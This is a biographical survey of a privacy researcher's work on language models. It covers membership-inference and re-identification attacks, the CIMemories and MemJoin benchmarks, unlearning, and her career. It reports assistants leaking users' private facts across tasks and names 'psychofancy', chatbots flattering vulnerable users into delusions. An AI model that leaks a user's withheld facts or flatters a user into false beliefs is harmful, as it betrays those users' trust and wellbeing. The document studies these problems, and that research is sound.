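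They also questioned whether exact membership is the right thing to test. If a model was trained on "Product launch in Q2, 2025", the phrase "Q2 2025 release" reveals the same secret, but a membership test counts it as a different text. When the researchers changed a few words in real training texts, the attacks usually classified the altered copies as non-members.

None of the five attacks was as strong as it could have been, because the researchers had not trained reference models for the purpose. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did so on a very large scale. Mireshghallah was again a co-author, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The attack, LiRA, works as follows:

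1. The attacker trains many reference models, in this case 128, each on a random half of a pool of text.
2. For any given text, about half of the reference models have seen it and half have not. This gives two sets of losses, one for each case.
3. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the text and checks which set it fits better.

The team trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. After each model had made a single pass through an amount of data suited to its size, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no simple relation to size. The near-chance results of 2024 were therefore partly due to weak attacks. But the stronger attack was still unreliable for any one text, and training 128 reference models is far too expensive for most attackers, especially if the target is a modern commercial model.

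Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference can work on whole documents and collections by combining weak signals from many paragraphs. This could help a publisher who suspects that a company trained a model on its archive, but not a patient concerned about a single note.

### Repetition and verbatim recall

The 2025 experiments are relevant to Mireshghallah's view that a model recites text word for word only after seeing it repeatedly. They show that repetition makes a text easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half of a dataset instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, even though the total amount of training stayed the same. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

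They then tested recall directly, using a model that had seen its training data once. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. None of the members was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

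The same experiment counts against the broader claim that one exposure leaves no trace, because LiRA could not otherwise have picked out so many members. Texts from late in training were easier to detect, which suggests that the trace fades. The recall test used a model with only 140 million parameters. The team found that, for a fixed amount of data, larger models were easier to attack, so a much larger model might reproduce more after one exposure.

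### What users disclose and whether scrubbing helps

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied what people tell chatbots. They used WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The team sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address. They used GPT-4 to sort these by task and by sensitive topic, and checked samples of its labels by hand. They also used a commercial Microsoft tool to find personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses.

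The tool flagged something in over 70% of users' queries, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People translating a letter or fixing a program may not think they are disclosing anything. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that falls outside the usual categories of identifying information. For example, the tool flagged nothing when one user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

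The 70% figure is a poor estimate of how many people reveal private facts about themselves. It includes the names of organizations and fictional characters, and the tool sometimes labeled code as web addresses. But WildChat's creators had already removed some identifying details, which would lower the count. The sample may also be unusual, because some users may have chosen WildChat to keep sensitive or forbidden requests off their own accounts. The paper is more convincing on the limits of automatic detection. It recommends that chatbots warn users before a message leaves their device.

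If people disclose this much, companies and hospitals need a safe way to share the resulting text. Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that deleting private details does not reliably preserve privacy. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how badly deletion fails. The paper appeared in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning.

Their attacker knows three facts about a person, perhaps from social media, and has a dataset with the identifying details removed. In the first stage, linking, a search program finds the record that best matches those facts in meaning, even if the wording differs. In the second stage, a language model compares that record with the person's original record, fact by fact, and scores how much of the original the attacker could infer. The researchers ran this attack on WildChat and on MedQA, a set of medical licensing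 exam questions with detailed patient descriptions.

The figures below are for MedQA. The last column shows how often a language model answered the exam questions correctly with each version of the patient descriptions.

| Version of the patient descriptions | Information still inferable | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 69% |
| After Microsoft's removal tool | 74% | 67% |
| Synthetic, without differential privacy | 48% | 61% |
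| Synthetic, with differential privacy (ε = 1024) | 10% | 42% |
| No description at all | – | 44% |

The main result is that the attack recovered 74% of the information from text processed by the removal tool. This is a share of the information, not of the patients, though the attacker linked 79% of the records correctly. The same attack recovered 85% from unaltered text (first row), so the tool reduced leakage by only 11 percentage points. A standard measure based on matching words would have hidden the problem, because it rated even the original text as 71% private.

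Differential privacy stopped most of the leakage, but it made the descriptions worse than useless for the exam. At a stricter setting, one artificial patient's description reported a normal physical examination but, a few sentences later, tenderness throughout the back and limbs. An ε of 1024 provides no meaningful mathematical guarantee of privacy, so the low leakage at that setting probably came largely from the loss of medical content. The researchers generated this text with GPT-2, and a newer model might preserve more of what doctors need.

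Some of the 74% is also information that a medical dataset is meant to share. A record with no symptoms or test results would protect the patient's privacy well but be useless to researchers. The harm comes from linking those details to a person, which is hard to prevent by deleting names alone.

### Law, policy and pluralistic alignment

Mireshghallah also worked with lawyers through GenLaw, a series of workshops on generative AI and law. She co-wrote the report on the first workshop in 2023 and spoke at the 2024 meeting in Washington, DC, about what differential privacy can and cannot do. The collaboration also produced *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a position paper on attempts to make a trained model forget something. NeurIPS selected it for an oral presentation in 2025. In it, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) separate two goals that policymakers often confuse. The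 first is to remove the influence of particular training data, which in the strictest case means retraining the model without it, and the second is to suppress certain outputs. Removing the data does not ensure that the outputs are suppressed, because a model that never trained on a picture of Spiderman may still draw him from what it learned elsewhere. Output filters are also imperfect, and they cannot control what people later do with an innocuous answer. They conclude that unlearning can support compliance with privacy or copyright law but is unlikely ever to guarantee it.

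Mireshghallah also co-authored *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (ICML 2024). On her homepage, she argues that training models toward the average of people's preferences erases minority viewpoints.

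## Meta, humans&amp; and the Carnegie Mellon appointment, 2025–2026

### Faculty search

Mireshghallah applied for faculty jobs in the last months of her postdoc. Her CV lists job talks at 15 universities between January and March 2025, including Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, ETH Zurich and EPFL. In the talk, *Privacy, Copyright and Data Integrity*, she argues that privacy can lead to better models, although she says most people associate it with friction.

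Her main example is a real ChatGPT request in which a journalist pasted in a WhatsApp conversation with the mother of a disabled child and asked for an article based on it. The published article overlapped with ChatGPT's version by more than 60%. The mother had told the journalist what could go into the article, but her conditions did not cover sending the messages to an AI company. She had also passed on the name of another mother, who was not part of the conversation.

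Mireshghallah finds all the obvious remedies inadequate. Deleting names leaves people identifiable, keeping such text out of training deprives models of data they need, and relying on people to be careful fails because even professionals forget. She concludes that researchers cannot study data, models and people separately and "set rigid rules" for each.

Much of the technical part is about membership inference. Her attack on hospital models had needed a reference model. In the talk she presented an alternative that she, Mattern and colleagues had published in 2023. The attacker makes small changes to a sentence and checks whether the model's loss rises. If the model trained on the original, the original should have a clearly lower loss than its "neighbors". The slides give this example:

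| Text | Loss |
|---|---|
| Mr. Smith has 5 mgs of Haloperidol everyday (original) | 7.0 |
| Mr. Smith has 10 gs of Haldol everyday | 7.5 |
| Mr. Smith has 20 gs of Advil everyday | 9.0 |
| Ms. Doe has 10 gs of Haloperidol everyday | 10.5 |

The neighbors average 9.0, or 2.0 more than the original, so the attack classifies the original as a member. A simple cut-off of 4 would have missed it. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on news articles, the neighborhood attack had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for an attack with a reference model and 0.64 for loss alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 29% of members, compared with 15% for the reference-model attack and 1% for loss alone. The attack can mistake machine-written text for training text, because a model also gives its own writing a lower loss than close variants of it. Another group used the same comparison to detect machine-written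 text.

Carnegie Mellon appointed Mireshghallah as an assistant professor in the Language Technologies Institute and the Department of Engineering and Public Policy. She is also to be a core member of CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. The post was due to start in fall 2026, so she spent the time before it in industry.

### Privacy beyond memorization

Mireshghallah joined the Alignment group at Meta's FAIR lab in May 2025. That year she and Tianshi Li argued in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization* that privacy research should look beyond the leakage of training data. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *PrivacyAlign* when they observe that privacy training for language models has focused on memorization and neglected what agents decide to disclose.

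Mireshghallah made the same case in her lectures that fall. One of her examples was a leak that did not depend on a model memorizing anything. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had a database containing users' chat histories that outsiders could open without a password.

One response is to send companies less personal information. Mireshghallah reports that leading models can still do a task when up to 85.7% of the personal details are removed from the request, but that they are bad at predicting which details the task requires. A medical example in her slides for *Contextual Privacy in LLMs* (2025) shows the danger of removing the wrong ones. A 34-year-old trans woman who takes estradiol reports a racing heart and shortness of breath. ChatGPT first suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that needs emergency treatment. Without the sensitive details, it dismisses that diagnosis.

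Bae, Mireshghallah and colleagues proposed a way to use such details without sending them to a company. Suppose Alice asks why she keeps getting a fever. A powerful remote model receives only the question and returns a list of things to check, such as how often the fever comes and whether she has traveled, with advice on interpreting the answers. A search of her encrypted records finds that the fever returns every two days and that she was recently in Africa. A small model on her device combines these facts and suggests malaria.

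With this kind of guidance, a model with one billion parameters outperformed an unguided GPT-4o on questions about long conversations. The search took less than a second on a million records. But the remote company still learns that Alice has a fever, and Mireshghallah lists choosing which questions to send as an open problem.

### CIMemories

Mireshghallah's main project at Meta was CIMemories (ICLR 2026), which she built with Neal Mangaokar, Kamalika Chaudhuri and four others. ConfAIde had tested models on secrets that came up in a single story or meeting, whereas CIMemories tests an assistant that already has a lot of information about its user.

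*Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes how it works. Each invented user has a detailed profile, which the model receives as its memory. The model then carries out tasks such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord. For every pairing of a fact with a task, a label records whether sharing the fact would be appropriate. The same fact can therefore be necessary in one message and a violation in the next, as in this simplified illustration:

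| Fact in memory | Letter to a new doctor | Letter to a financial aid office |
|---|---|---|
| Higher dose of blood pressure medication | Necessary | Inappropriate |
| Recent loss of income | Inappropriate | Necessary |

In Mireshghallah's example from the benchmark, a model writing to a financial aid office about a change in the user's finances mentioned the new dose and the date the doctor prescribed it.

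The headline result concerns OpenAI's GPT-5. After one task, it had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6% of them at least once, and when the researchers ran each prompt five times, 25.1%. These percentages count facts that ever leaked, so they can only accumulate. A simple calculation helps to show how much of the rise comes from repetition alone. If every task had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing a given fact, the chance of at least one leak in 40 tasks would be

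1 − (1 − 0.001)^40 ≈ 3.9%

| Use | Illustration: independent leaks | Measured for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, run once | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 40 tasks, run once | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 40 tasks, run five times | 18.1% | 25.1% |

Repetition explains a good part of the increase, but the measured figure for 40 tasks is more than twice the calculated one. The later tasks were probably riskier on average than the first. An average chance of about 0.25% per task would produce the measured 9.6%. At that rate, five runs of every task would expose about 40% of the facts, but the measured figure was 25.1%, which suggests that repeated runs often leak the same facts.

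GPT-5's rate of leaks per message therefore did not rise as it went on. But the running total matters more to the user than the rate, because nobody can take back a fact once the wrong person has read it.

GPT-5 was far from the worst model in the test. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for leading models on CIMemories. Mireshghallah notes, however, that models with few violations often achieve this by withholding too much, including facts the task requires.

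### What later studies found

The most encouraging follow-up is *It Takes Two* (2026), which presents the training method SELFCI. Over 48 CIMemories tasks, the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with four billion parameters, leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld. An earlier training method, which rewards a model for including required words and leaving out forbidden ones, reduced this to about 21%, and SELFCI kept it below 5%. Even a small model can therefore learn to leak much less, at least on invented profiles.

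*Privacy Collapse* found that ordinary fine-tuning can also make models worse at telling which facts are necessary to share and which are inappropriate. A model trained to be more helpful may include whatever it remembers, so a visa application it writes might mention a family dispute over an inheritance.

CIMemories gives the model a finished list of facts, whereas real assistants build their memories from conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what can go wrong in that process. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counseling program at a particular clinic. No single session reveals the secret, but together they show where and when the user is going for counseling. The assistant might then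 mention the counseling in something as ordinary as a packing list.

The benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 such cases. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B memories from six memory systems and told it not to volunteer private facts. The model revealed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system, and in 22.9% when it could read the complete conversations. A case counted only if at least two of three answers gave away the secret.

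LangMem had the lowest rate in large part because it supplied all the relevant details in only 60.2% of trials. When it did, the model revealed the secret in 13.8% of answers, almost the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, the system with the highest rate. The model completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any of the six systems, so these figures may not carry over to stronger assistants.

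Tamber and colleagues question how such benchmarks decide what counts as a leak. CIMemories uses a language model as the judge, which they say replaces people's views with the model's biases. They collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on pairs of agent responses. Two people agreed on whether a response leaked private information 78.4% of the time, so even a perfect automated judge would often disagree with somebody, and small differences between models on any of these tests should not be taken too seriously. The researchers then used the judgments and people's written reasons to train small models, which came closer to human views of privacy.

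### The move to humans&

In *Why I Joined humans&*, an essay from January 2026, Mireshghallah writes that she had planned to stay at Meta until her faculty job began. She was "fine" there, though the lab's vision and mission did not match her own. One Thursday in November 2025, she caught up with Eric Zelikman, who was starting humans&. She spoke to the other founders over the weekend and resigned from Meta the following Monday.

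Mireshghallah said she joined humans& because Zelikman wanted to build models around people's long-term good and their relationships with one another, an approach she had been arguing for in her job talks. She had previously avoided startups because she thought many were driven by hype, money or a narrow idea of artificial general intelligence.

She joined before the company raised its seed round. By January 2026 it had raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.48 billion without having released a product, Johnivan (2026) reported in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. The five founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI, the Stanford psychologist Noah Goodman, and Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee. Taylor Sorensen, the lead author of the paper on pluralistic alignment that Mireshghallah co-wrote, also joined.

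According to Johnivan, humans& wants its assistant to take part in people's everyday messages with friends, family and colleagues. Such an assistant would receive information from one person that it should not reveal to another, which is the problem ConfAIde and CIMemories test.

The company's most recent release is Weight Teleportation, a tool for training large models that it open-sourced in November 2026, according to a news item on Simplify's *Humans And* page. In reinforcement learning, one group of machines generates answers while another updates the model, and the updated model has to be copied to the first group repeatedly. The tool compresses the changes, so that each update to a 445-gigabyte model takes up only 2.65 gigabytes, and the machines generating answers pause for about 0.22 seconds. This work is very different from Mireshghallah's published research, and the news item does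 not mention her.

Mireshghallah acknowledged in the essay that many young academics who join a startup before starting a faculty job never take up the post, but wrote that she had "ALWAYS wanted to be faculty". She was already recruiting students, applying for grants and working with Carnegie Mellon researchers, and she hoped to keep both jobs.

In March 2026, Mireshghallah's homepage still listed fall 2026 as her start date at Carnegie Mellon. By August 7, her Future of Life Institute profile listed her as an assistant professor, but the fall term had not begun, so she may not have started yet. It is also unconfirmed whether she has stayed at humans& alongside the university post.

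### Outcomes or fixed rules

Mireshghallah wrote two essays in early 2026 on how companies should approach privacy in AI. She says almost all AI companies want a privacy expert to write a list of rules and then train the model to follow it for everyone. She would rather models consider how a disclosure will affect people over time, including their finances, education and relationships.

In one of her examples, a user has paid privately for an abortion to keep it off the record. The user's assistant later negotiates with an insurer over an unrelated bill. Mentioning the cost of the abortion might help by supporting a claim of financial hardship, but the consequences could be catastrophic. In another example, an employee learns of a colleague's serious mistake. Telling the boss may earn the employee some credit that day but lose the colleague's trust for years.

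The case for fixed rules is still strong. A user can understand a rule such as "never send health information to my employer without asking me" and know in advance what the assistant will do. An auditor can test whether the assistant obeys it. But when a model sends a message, nobody can check its forecast of how the message will affect a friendship or an insurance premium five years later. Hospitals and banks also have legal duties of confidentiality, which they can't set aside just because a model predicts that a disclosure will turn out well.

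The idea of long-term social good is also risky because someone has to define it. Mireshghallah gives the example of location tracking during the Covid pandemic, which could save lives or enable surveillance. A government like the one she grew up under could call surveillance a social good, and a firm rule against sharing location data would protect people better than a model that weighs the benefits.

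She argues that rules fail on ordinary cases. A model should not reveal a private person's address, for instance, but it should give the address of the nearest hospital. A rule based on the type of information would get one of these wrong. MemJoin exposes another problem, since a filter that checks each memory as it is stored would not flag a date or a booking code.

Rules can instead govern who may receive a memory, as in *Authorization Before Context* (2026) and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026). The advantage of this approach is that a model can't leak what it never receives. The system Mireshghallah designed with Bae also has a fixed rule that Alice's records never go to the remote model, however useful they might be there. Firm limits like these seem right for deciding which information a model can reach. But they can't decide how much of a permitted medical history belongs in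 a particular letter, and her argument for judgment is much stronger there.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Mireshghallah also argues that "scaling won't fix this". In about two years, the best models' scores on a set of difficult math problems rose from roughly 25% to nearly 100%, and coding scores also rose quickly, but results on ConfAIde's meeting summaries stayed almost flat. In her view, this is because a computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives a clear signal to train on, while privacy questions often have several reasonable answers. She thinks models need to learn which facts become revealing in combination, how much detail to give and when to hold back.

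The flat line is limited evidence because it rests on 20 invented meetings. Goel and Gurevych found that leak rates vary widely among capable agents, which supports the narrower claim that general ability is not enough to prevent leaks. But SELFCI's success with a small model suggests that training aimed directly at the problem can help. Human judgments like those in *PrivacyAlign* can also guide training where no single answer is correct.

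In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, Mireshghallah goes further and writes that these failures "worsen as models grow more capable." Her own comparison shows only privacy scores staying flat while other abilities improve, although a more capable assistant with access to more of a user's life could do more damage at the same leak rate.

### Surveillance, chatbots and delusion

In the same statement, Mireshghallah presents privacy as a matter of existential safety, which usually means preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. She uses the term more broadly, to include protecting the conditions people need to govern themselves. She argues that AI surveillance takes away people's outward freedom and that manipulative chatbots take away their users' freedom of thought.

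The second concern has led her into research on mental health. She uses "psychofancy" to describe how a chatbot that flatters its users, writes persuasively and is available at any hour can draw a vulnerable person into harmful beliefs. With a research grant from OpenAI, she is studying how conversations reinforce delusions, encourage dangerous behavior and weaken a person's ability to test beliefs against reality. She describes the work as under way and gives no results.

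OpenAI is funding the research and collaborating on it. The collaboration could help because a chatbot company can see patterns across conversations that outside researchers cannot. But OpenAI also has an interest in what the research finds about its own product, so the papers will need to state who controlled the data and the decision to publish.
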